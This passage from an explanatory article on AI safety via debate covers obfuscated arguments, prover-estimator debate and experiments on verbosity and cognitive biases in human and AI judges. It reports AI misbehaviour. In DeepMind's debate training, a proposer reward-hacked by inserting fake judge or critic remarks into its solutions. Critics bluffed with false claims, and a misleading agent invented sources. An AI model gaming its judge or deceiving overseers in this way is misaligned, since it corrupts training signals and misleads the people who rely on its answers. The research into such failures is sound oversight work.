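All these rules depend on the honest debater knowing which claim to attack, which isn't always the case. Barnes noticed this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the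 mistake.

An obfuscated argument is a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can answer every question consistently, and a saved copy of that debater can't locate the flaw either.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can split the range that must contain the smaller factor into two parts and claim that neither part contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can respond to the quick test in a similar way, by saying that the proof behind it contains an error somewhere.

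Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular example would defeat debate, since a judge could see that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. They worried more about arguments that look ordinary. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a related statement A that has about an even chance of being true, and assert two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

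Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is. The debater can split each assertion in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. Seven rounds of splitting give 128 claims, only one of them false, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. But Barnes told Filan that they hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had written some of these arguments and judged informally that a debater could get good at writing them with practice. Barnes might notice that an argument in mechanics was oddly complicated, but she wouldn't know what a normal argument looks like in quantum physics.

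### One flaw in a hundred steps

Suppose a dishonest debater gives a 100-step argument with one false step. The honest critic knows the conclusion is false, but every step looks equally plausible. If the critic can challenge only one step and guesses at random, they will find the flaw 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge examines a sound step and rules for the false conclusion.

The judge also learns little from a step that passes. Suppose that the judge starts at even odds between a fully sound argument and one with a single flaw, and checks steps at random without checking any twice:

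| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw, if there is one | Judge's confidence in the argument if every checked step is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 90% | 90.9% |

Obfuscated arguments are the extreme case of false claims taking longer to refute than to make. In the earlier model of time, the share of claims left unanswered was 1 − *a*/*r*. If an obfuscated argument is large enough, the time *r* needed to refute it is longer than any debate could last, so the share is close to 1. A dishonest debater needs only one such argument, whereas Gish needed dozens of claims.

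A word limit doesn't solve this, because the debater never has to write out the whole argument. If the debater splits a claim in two each round and the critic picks which half to debate next, 20 rounds take only 40 short claims, but the full argument has 1,048,576 final steps. If just one of those steps is false, a critic who picks at random will reach it about once in a million debates.

Turn limits don't solve the problem either. The chance of finding the flaw grows only in proportion to the number of challenges, so ten challenges to the 100-step argument give a 10% chance. Fewer rounds leave fewer final steps, but each step is then larger and harder for the judge to check. A limit would work if it kept the whole argument short enough to check completely, but Barnes and Christiano point out that elaborate debate rules would then be unnecessary, because both sides could write out their arguments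 in full and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

Strict limits would also exclude honest arguments, which can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for two of their physics answers, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The two sides' probabilities for the claims at the ends of the branches differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

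The judge could instead reject any long argument that the critic says is flawed, but then a dishonest critic could defeat a sound argument in one sentence by claiming it has an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can safely trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors. They thought many important decisions don't have arguments like that.

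### Replacing the search for a flaw with probabilities

The 2023 proof by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem by requiring the proposer to write out every step of an agreed procedure, which the critic could also run. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, dropped that requirement and gave the critic an easier job. The proposer, which they call the prover, still breaks its answer into subclaims. The critic becomes an estimator, which says how likely each subclaim is to be true and never has to name a flaw. After the estimator has given a probability for the prover's answer, each round goes roughly as follows:

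1. The prover splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, a person judges the current claim directly. The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and larger errors earn more. Before the last round, the rules measure error by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. Even if the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other, they are still checked against the person's judgement in the last round.

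Consider the 100-step argument again, with all the steps in one round and a person who checks the step that the prover picks. The estimator knows that one step is false but not which, so it gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance of following. Suppose the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either. It picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, the prover gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 points, and if the step is false, it loses 0.99. Its average gain is

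0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The estimator has stopped the prover from gaining anything from the false argument, even though it hasn't found the flaw. If the prover knew which step was false, it could gain 0.99 by picking that step and saying the estimator's probability was too high, but that would expose the error in its own argument. Adding more doubtful claims doesn't help the prover either, because the estimator can give each one a low probability instead of refuting it.

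### What stability demands

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose all 100 steps are correct and the prover knows it. The estimator again gives each step 99% and says the conclusion doesn't follow. The prover can pick any step, say that 99% is too low and be certain to gain 0.01. But this is a tiny penalty for being completely wrong about the conclusion. With 1,000 steps, the penalty would be 0.001.

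The proof rules this out by assuming that an honest prover's argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε* whenever each subclaim has probability at most *ε* of being wrong. In the 100-step chain, if one step is false and each is equally likely to be it, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to fail, so *ρ* is 100.

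For comparison, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds of them do. As with the 66 papers out of 99, about a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If those errors are random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is only 4.

Stability also determines how much training the method needs. The number of debates before the prover and estimator get a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. Suppose each claim rests on three true subclaims and the debate lasts ten rounds. If a claim needs all three, *ρ* is 3 and this factor is 3^10, or 59,049. If any two are enough, *ρ* is 1.5 and the factor is about 58.

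The assumption protects honest provers with true answers. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds without it, but only on average over many questions, not in every debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explain that the protocol returns no answer if an argument isn't stable. This is safe, but not very useful if most important arguments are like the 100-step chain.

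A prover can make an argument more stable by supporting each claim with several pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide. This works only if the evidence is independent, which the protocol doesn't check. In the museum example, one dealer's forgeries would count as several votes. For mathematics, where a single false step can invalidate a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs for the proof checker Lean and use probabilities for less exact claims.

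The proof also leaves open how to find a good estimator. It shows that, if each round has few subclaims, there is one that needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. Each extra subclaim multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by more than eight. But the proof's procedure for constructing this estimator requires the true answers, so nobody can run it in practice. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a similar estimator.

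### Training language models on the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of up to several thousand words. The prover and the estimator started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters. The prover argued for a candidate answer by splitting it into subclaims. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge. They checked the last subclaim several times, and the majority verdict decided the outcome.

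Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover, using reinforcement learning, only every fifth iteration, so it had at most about 20 updates. They spaced these out to let the estimator adapt to the prover before the prover changed again, as the theory requires.

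Neither model clearly learned its role. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou also trained versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the estimator's errors still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest version took four days to complete 120 iterations.

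A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's first subclaim didn't properly represent the answer it was supposed to support, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had the passage in front of it. Four assumptions behind the theory therefore failed in practice:

| Assumption | What happened in training |
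|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are accurate | They varied widely and didn't consistently improve |
| Subclaims support the conclusion in a stable way | They drifted away from the claim they were meant to support |
| Each side learns a good response to the other | The prover hardly changed |
| The judge's verdicts are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

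Guan and Hou call these failures structural and not a result of the models' size, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations. A prover that can't break an answer into relevant subclaims gives the estimator little to learn from, whatever the rules are. Guan and Hou list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the limitations, and models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones they tested. They also say the results don't refute the theory.

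The experiment provides even less evidence about obfuscated arguments, because Guan and Hou didn't plant hidden flaws or measure whether the prover produced any. They recommend first making the judge's verdicts reliable, then training the estimator on a cleaned-up set of subclaims, and testing it against deliberately hidden flaws only once training is stable.

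## Longer arguments before human and AI judges

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour the longer argument whether or not the extra length adds support. It is one threat to the reliable verdicts that Guan and Hou called for. A debater facing a judge with this bias can gain from flooding even if the opponent answers every claim. In most older experiments on the number of arguments, readers saw only one side. Two studies from October 2026 are closer to AI debate because people judged an exchange between two AI systems.

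### An extra reason in a detective story

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the verdicts of 369 people, who each judged one debate about a short detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the story and were told not to invent facts, but the participants saw only the debate. Each debater spoke three times, first setting out facts that suited its case, then making its accusation, and finally rebutting its opponent's. Participants earned a small bonus for choosing the side that accused the real culprit.

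The researchers generated a plain debate for each of four stories, then had a language model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to one early fact and weighs everything else against it.
- **Fallacy:** the debater relies on a fallacy, such as treating two options as the only ones.
- **Jargon:** the debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or technical language.
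- **Verbosity:** the debater adds another supporting reason, with its own facts.

They did this to each side in turn and made two versions each time, which gave 64 rewritten debates and 4 plain ones.

The verbosity condition is relevant to claim flooding because the longer speeches contained more claims, not padding. In one story, a guest steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom during a cocktail party. The main argument against Colonel Barrow, who is innocent, is that he went to a restroom from which he could have seen the necklace. The longer accusation adds that his baggy suit had large pockets. Additions like this seem to have lengthened the accusation from three sentences to five, and the rebuttal from five to seven.

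Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not answer the added reason. One participant who read a longer case against the colonel voted for it, calling it more persuasive because of the pockets. The thief was actually another guest, whose high heels had marked the bedroom carpet.

### How far the verdicts moved

The first speaker won the votes of 66.9% of participants when the researchers rewrote that speaker's side, and 49.7% when they rewrote the second speaker's side. Liu and colleagues put the average shift towards the rewritten side at half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

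The estimated shift for verbosity alone was 11.1 points, but only 72 people judged those debates, and the interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3. The p-value was .052, or .209 after correcting for testing four effects, so the experiment doesn't establish that the extra reason worked by itself. The other three estimates were between 7.1 and 9.2 points. Chance could easily explain the differences among the four, so there is no good reason to call verbosity the strongest effect.

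The average may also combine different effects for the two speakers. In the plain debates, 70.8% of participants voted for the first speaker. Compared with that, rewriting the first speaker's side didn't raise its share of the vote, while rewriting the second speaker's side lowered the first speaker's share by 21 percentage points. Only 72 people saw a plain debate, so this pattern could be partly luck.

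A judge can reasonably be persuaded by an extra reason, because the added facts came from the story and a second piece of evidence should count for something. But the researchers had prepared two reasons for accusing each suspect, and the judge goes wrong by treating the longer list as the stronger case when the other side didn't get to use its second reason.

The rewriting helped a side whether it was right or wrong, so it had little effect on overall accuracy. The published counts imply that just over 51% of verdicts were correct in both the plain and the rewritten debates, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

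These debaters added one reason to a speech and kept to the facts, whereas a real flooder would add many claims, some of them false. A flood could therefore have a larger effect, or a smaller one if the judge became suspicious. The way the researchers selected debates probably increased the measured effect. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, and otherwise generated a new version. An unscreened longer speech might have less effect on people.

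### Did noticing help?

After the verdict, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating. Of those who had read a rewritten debate, 55% said they had, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% of the people who saw a rewritten debate (88 of 297) correctly identified the rewritten side. They had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. The 33 people who identified the kind of manipulation had also voted for the rewritten side less often (46% versus 60%), though that difference could be due to chance.

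This doesn't show that noticing protected anyone. The questions came after the vote, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Those who picked out the rewritten side were also no more accurate about the culprit (52% versus 51%). That makes sense, because the rewritten side was telling the truth about half the time, so a judge who discounts it for its style will reject some correct accusations.

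An extra reason was easier to spot than the other manipulations. Of the 72 people who judged debates containing one, 15 (21%) identified both the side that used it and the type of manipulation, compared with about 8% for each of the others. But familiarity with a manipulation made no difference to how often participants voted for the side that used it.

### Speaking first

Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%. Participants also chose the rewritten side more often when it spoke first, 67% of the time versus 50% when it spoke second.

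These figures suggest a large advantage for the first speaker, but the design allows another explanation. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories, and the innocent suspect's accuser always spoke first in the other two. The results would look the same if the culprit happened to be easier to identify in the debates about the two stories where the culprit's accuser opened. Liu and colleagues argue that balancing the order across stories removes this problem, but four stories are too few for that.

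Some of their other data suggest that the difference was not only due to the stories' difficulty. The stories came from a mystery website whose readers vote on each suspect. In the two stories where the culprit's accuser opened, 82% and 58% of the votes on the culprit were "guilty", compared with 88% and 66% in the other two. The culprits in those other two stories were therefore, if anything, slightly easier to identify from the full text. The six AI judges also did better on those two stories, giving 8 correct verdicts out of 12 on the plain debates, compared with 5 out of 12 on the first pair. However, the participants read debates instead of full stories, and the AI judges may have had an order bias of their own. Showing the same debate in both orders would settle the question.

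Speaking order can affect AI judges too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on claims about Covid and the climate depended partly on whether the correct side spoke first.

### Three turns of 100 words

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, so the judge read no more than about 600 words. The copies wrote each round simultaneously, and the researchers prepared every debate in both speaking orders.

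About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debate was about a narrower question, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Participants answered that question before and after reading the debate.

The debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two answers, and the participants' accuracy did not clearly change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had started ten points lower and so had more mistakes to correct, which may explain part of the difference.

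Carro and colleagues used the same word limit in every debate, so we can't attribute the gain to it. They chose the limit to hold people's attention. With longer turns, the gain might have been larger, smaller or absent. Either the presence of an opponent or the choice of topics could explain the improvement.

Short debates don't guarantee accurate verdicts either. Liu and colleagues timed reading at 600 words a minute, and the timers totalled 61 to 83 seconds, so their debates had roughly 610 to 830 words. The shortest was about as long as Carro and colleagues' limit allowed, yet participants were right only about half the time. The two studies' tasks differed too much for this comparison to test the effect of length.

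The studies' results also differ on whether confident judges are more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read debates in several of their conditions. Overall, 61% of them were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. In the detective debates, participants who chose one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

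AI judges had mixed results on the same science debates:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are clearly larger than chance would explain. Most of these models could probably answer many of the questions correctly before the debates, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also told some judges to adopt a mistaken belief but to revise it if the debate gave them good reason. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 13% before the debates and 8% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. It's hard to say how much these results reflect persuasion and how much they reflect which instruction each model followed.

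### Padded answers

The early evidence of verbosity bias in AI judges comes from comparisons of chatbot answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises research from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality. In some tests it preferred long answers even when they were wrong. Training a model on such a judge's preferences would reward padding unless something discouraged it, such as the word limits that Google DeepMind has since placed on an AI critic.

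People have a similar preference, at least for some material. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared spoken replies from AI systems, human judges favoured longer replies by 12.9% on the benchmark's measure, and AI judges favoured them by 17.3%. Some of this may not be bias, because the longer replies may sometimes have been better. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports signs that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 sometimes favour a long answer where people chose a short one.

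Results for more recent judges depend on the test. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the same five, on ordinary pairs of chatbot answers. They measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, where zero means no relationship.

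| Judge | Soumik: preference for the padded answer (−1 to 1) | Norman and colleagues: correlation of length with verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

A score of +0.44 means Llama chose the padded answer 44 percentage points more often than the short one. In the ordinary pairs, length barely correlated with the verdict for any of the 21 judges, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The highest correlation was about 0.01.

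Both results can be right. Ordinary answers also differ in accuracy and relevance, so a judge may pay little attention to length, but length may decide the judgment when the content is the same. The padding test is the better guide to debate because a debater can lengthen a speech on purpose. But the test used only 50 pairs, and its newest models date from 2025.

The judges in Soumik's test didn't simply reward length. All five models chose a complete answer over a cut-off version of it at least 88% of the time.

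Reward models score answers while another model is being trained, and some now favor concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where each had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. One based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, was right 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was padded. The other four were more accurate when the correct solution was concise, including one whose accuracy was 81.2% in that case and 56.2% when the correct solution was padded.

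A preference for short answers would discourage padding, but it could also hurt an honest debater whose refutation is longer than the claim it answers.

### When the extra length contains reasons

A judge that ignores length can still respond to additional reasons. Liu and colleagues' published verdicts show how six AI judges reacted to the longer detective speeches. Each judge had eight chances to switch to the side with the extra reason after voting against that side in the plain debate:

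| Judge | Switched to the side with the extra reason |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 |

GPT-5.4 switched its verdict six times, even though the length of ordinary answers had almost no relationship with its verdicts in Norman and colleagues' test. These counts overestimate how often an extra reason works, because the researchers kept only debates that had moved at least one of the six judges. That selection also makes it more striking that Gemini 3.1 Pro never switched. Newer models may behave differently.

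Long arguments can also be harder to assess. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked language models to rank the arguments in online debates and compared their rankings with those of a formal method. With plain instructions, the models generally did worse on longer arguments. Worked examples or prompts to reason step by step reduced the problem.

### One misleading adviser, from a sentence to three paragraphs

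In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (April 2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues varied the length of a false argument. They had an AI judge answer multiple-choice questions after reading the opinions of five other agents. Four tried to answer correctly, while the fifth argued for a particular wrong answer and was allowed to invent sources. The researchers lengthened the fifth agent's argument in stages from one sentence to three paragraphs, which made it roughly five times as long.

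They reported the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available model from 2024, and used the same size for the judge and the other agents. The table gives the judge's accuracy with the shortest and longest misleading arguments:

| Task | 7B, one sentence | 7B, three paragraphs | 14B, one sentence | 14B, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender question, answer in the text | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
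| Gender question, answer not in the text | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Race question, answer in the text | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| Race question, answer not in the text | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Science and engineering exam | 35.5% | 33.5% | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| Social science exam | 55.5% | 54.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Humanities exam | 38.0% | 35.3% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| Other exam subjects | 35.0% | 33.3% | 43.0% | 41.3% |
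| Deciding whether a tool is needed | 57.8% | 56.9% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Choosing the right tool | 73.8% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

The smaller model lost between one and four points on every task. The larger one lost very little on most tasks, but about ten points on gender and race questions whose answers were in the text. The gender and race sets contain thousands of questions, so that drop is unlikely to be chance, but some of the exam differences amount to only a few questions.

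One example shows how the longer argument could persuade. In a short text, a man at a crisis centre had recently started getting counselling, and a woman there was an experienced therapist who was able to help. The question is who provides counselling. Several agents correctly said the woman, each giving a one-sentence reason. The misleading agent took five sentences to argue that the text didn't give enough information, and the larger model agreed with it.

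Ko and colleagues suggest that one long-winded agent can lower accuracy as much as additional misleading agents. That is roughly true of the smaller model. But on questions about race with the answer in the text, the larger model's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 81.2% when the argument was lengthened, and to 73.4% when a second misleading agent replaced one of the honest ones.

The longer arguments presumably contained more claims, but the researchers didn't count the claims. The honest agents also never replied to the misleading one, so the experiment shows how these judges respond to a longer false argument when nobody refutes it.

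## Google DeepMind's word limits on an AI critic

A judge's weakness for long arguments matters more in training than in a single debate, because a model that repeatedly argues before the same judge can learn what wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model both to solve mathematics problems and to attack solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. In early runs without a length limit, the attacks grew much longer and won on almost all problems. The researchers got the training to work by limiting each attack to 50, 100 or 150 words.

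### One model in two roles

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Reward hacking happens when the model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

Here the judge's verdict was the reward. The proposer wrote a solution ending in a final answer, and the critic then wrote an attack on the solution. The same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles under different instructions. In either role, it could reason privately at any length before writing the text the judge would see.

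The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged. Alone, it solved about 66% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it. Kenton and colleagues wanted a judge weaker than the model it was judging because they expect developers to use each generation of AI to train the next. Both models date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

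The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, whatever it thought of the reasoning. It voted eight times on each debate, and the proposer's reward was the share of votes it won. If six votes went to the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Apart from penalties for breaking the rules, the rewards always summed to one, so each side could gain only what the other lost.

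The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, and all had known answers. In the debates, the researchers used these answers only to measure accuracy. They also trained the model in two other ways for comparison. In one, the judge saw the solution without a critic. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the known one, which gave a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve.

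### What went wrong without a limit

Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's early dominance to verbosity bias in the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed during these runs. We should expect this when one side nearly always wins, because the proposer can only learn if correct solutions get more reward than wrong ones. If the critic gets all eight votes either way, both kinds of solution get no reward.

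The paper describes these runs in only a few sentences. It gives no word counts, win rates or training curves for them, so we don't know how long the critiques were when the judge began to fail.

The researchers also did not count the critic's claims. The long critiques may have contained many false objections, which would be claim flooding, or one objection with a lot of padding. A word limit restricts both. In the main experiment, the researchers instructed the critic to look for a single error that changed the answer and to leave out minor issues. If the early critics had similar instructions and followed them, padding is the more likely explanation.

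### Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words

The researchers told the critic not to exceed the limit and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still gain by exceeding the limit if the extra words won enough votes to outweigh the penalty. The limit didn't apply to the proposer's solution or to either side's private reasoning, so the critic could search for a flaw at any length before reporting it briefly.

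Kenton and colleagues did one run with each of the three limits, plus a fourth run with different instructions for the critic. They report similar progress and peak accuracy at all three limits. Results varied about as much across the debate runs as across repeated runs without a critic. But with one run per limit, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between 50 words and 150. They also report no test of a limit above 150 words, so the results don't show how high a limit can be before it stops working.

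At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. However, the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

Instructing the critic to be honest did not remove the need for a word limit. The standard instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. Under the alternative instructions, it was never to suggest that a solution was correct and, if it found no error, was to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. Early in training the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way under both sets of instructions, because it got no reward for conceding.

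Limiting the length of the solution didn't help either. In a separate test with no critic, the proposer had to write its solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version without a critic and then fell faster, even though short steps should have been easier for the judge to check. Kenton and colleagues speculate that the formatting rules used up capacity that the model needed for the mathematics.

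### Accuracy, and a judge that stayed reliable for longer

The table shows peak accuracy on problems that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

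The critic helped more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its solutions began to include remarks written to look like comments from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept matching the true answers for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. A developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability matters more than the two extra points at the peak.

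Part of the stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. Both changes could delay reward hacking as well as learning. Training without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

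In preliminary tests, debates did no better than the judge alone when the critic wasn't being trained or when the rules allowed a draw.

### Cheap attacks on a sound answer

The single-step challenge is meant to protect an honest critic from a proposer who makes many false claims. In the DeepMind experiment, the critic was the one making claims that were easier to make than to refute, so the proposer could present a sound solution and still lose. Gish also spent most of his time attacking a sound case, but his opponents got another speech. In the basic version of the experiment, the proposer could not reply, so the judge had to refute the critic without help.

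One of the debates shows how much work that can be. The problem asked which values of *x* make three logarithmic expressions a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio. The proposer correctly answered 64 and ¼. In about 80 words, the critic accused the proposer of contradicting itself over the case in which the first term is zero, but the proposer had checked that case separately and ruled it out. The judge wrote well over 1,000 words before rejecting the objection, though some of that work would have been needed to check the solution even without a critic.

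A word limit doesn't make an objection like this any cheaper to refute, but it restricts how many the critic can make. Imagine that each false objection takes 25 words, that the judge wrongly accepts 5% of them, and that a single mistake costs the proposer the vote. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the risk to a sound solution is:

| Length of critique | False objections | Chance that the judge accepts at least one |
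|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 2 | 10% |
| 150 words | 6 | 26% |
| 1,000 words | 40 | 87% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why limiting only the critic can help when an equal limit on both sides might not. The proposer keeps all the space it needs for its solution. An objection like the one about the logarithms takes 80 words, so even the highest of the three limits would have left the critic room for only one.

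False objections may also take little effort because a critic can reuse them. When Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer, without a critic, on a fifth of the problems, reward hacking began sooner. Skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. The researchers suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while the mathematics varies. If so, a critic could use the same kind of complaint against thousands of solutions, but would have to search each solution for a real error.

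Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require the critic to be truthful. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who makes the best available case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. A false objection does little harm if correct solutions still earn more than wrong ones on average. Even with limits in place, the critics fell short of this ideal. They pointed out specific mistakes, but also wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against the solution.

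### A weaker judge and an added rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its written response below 50 words, which left it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic now mostly bluffed, making false claims about what the solution or the question said, and the judge often believed them. The critic's valid criticisms were nearly always about copying mistakes.

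Next, the researchers let the proposer write a rebuttal, under the same kind of word limit as the critic. The judge's reliability and the proposer's accuracy were both highest with a critique and a rebuttal, lower with only a critique, and lowest with neither. With the rebuttal, a proposer trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained under the normal judge with only a critique. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference.

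In one of these debates, the critic urged the judge to examine a piece of calculus in the solution but never named an error. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard and correct. The weakened judge wrote four sentences accepting the solution. Neither side mentioned that the final answer didn't depend on that calculus.

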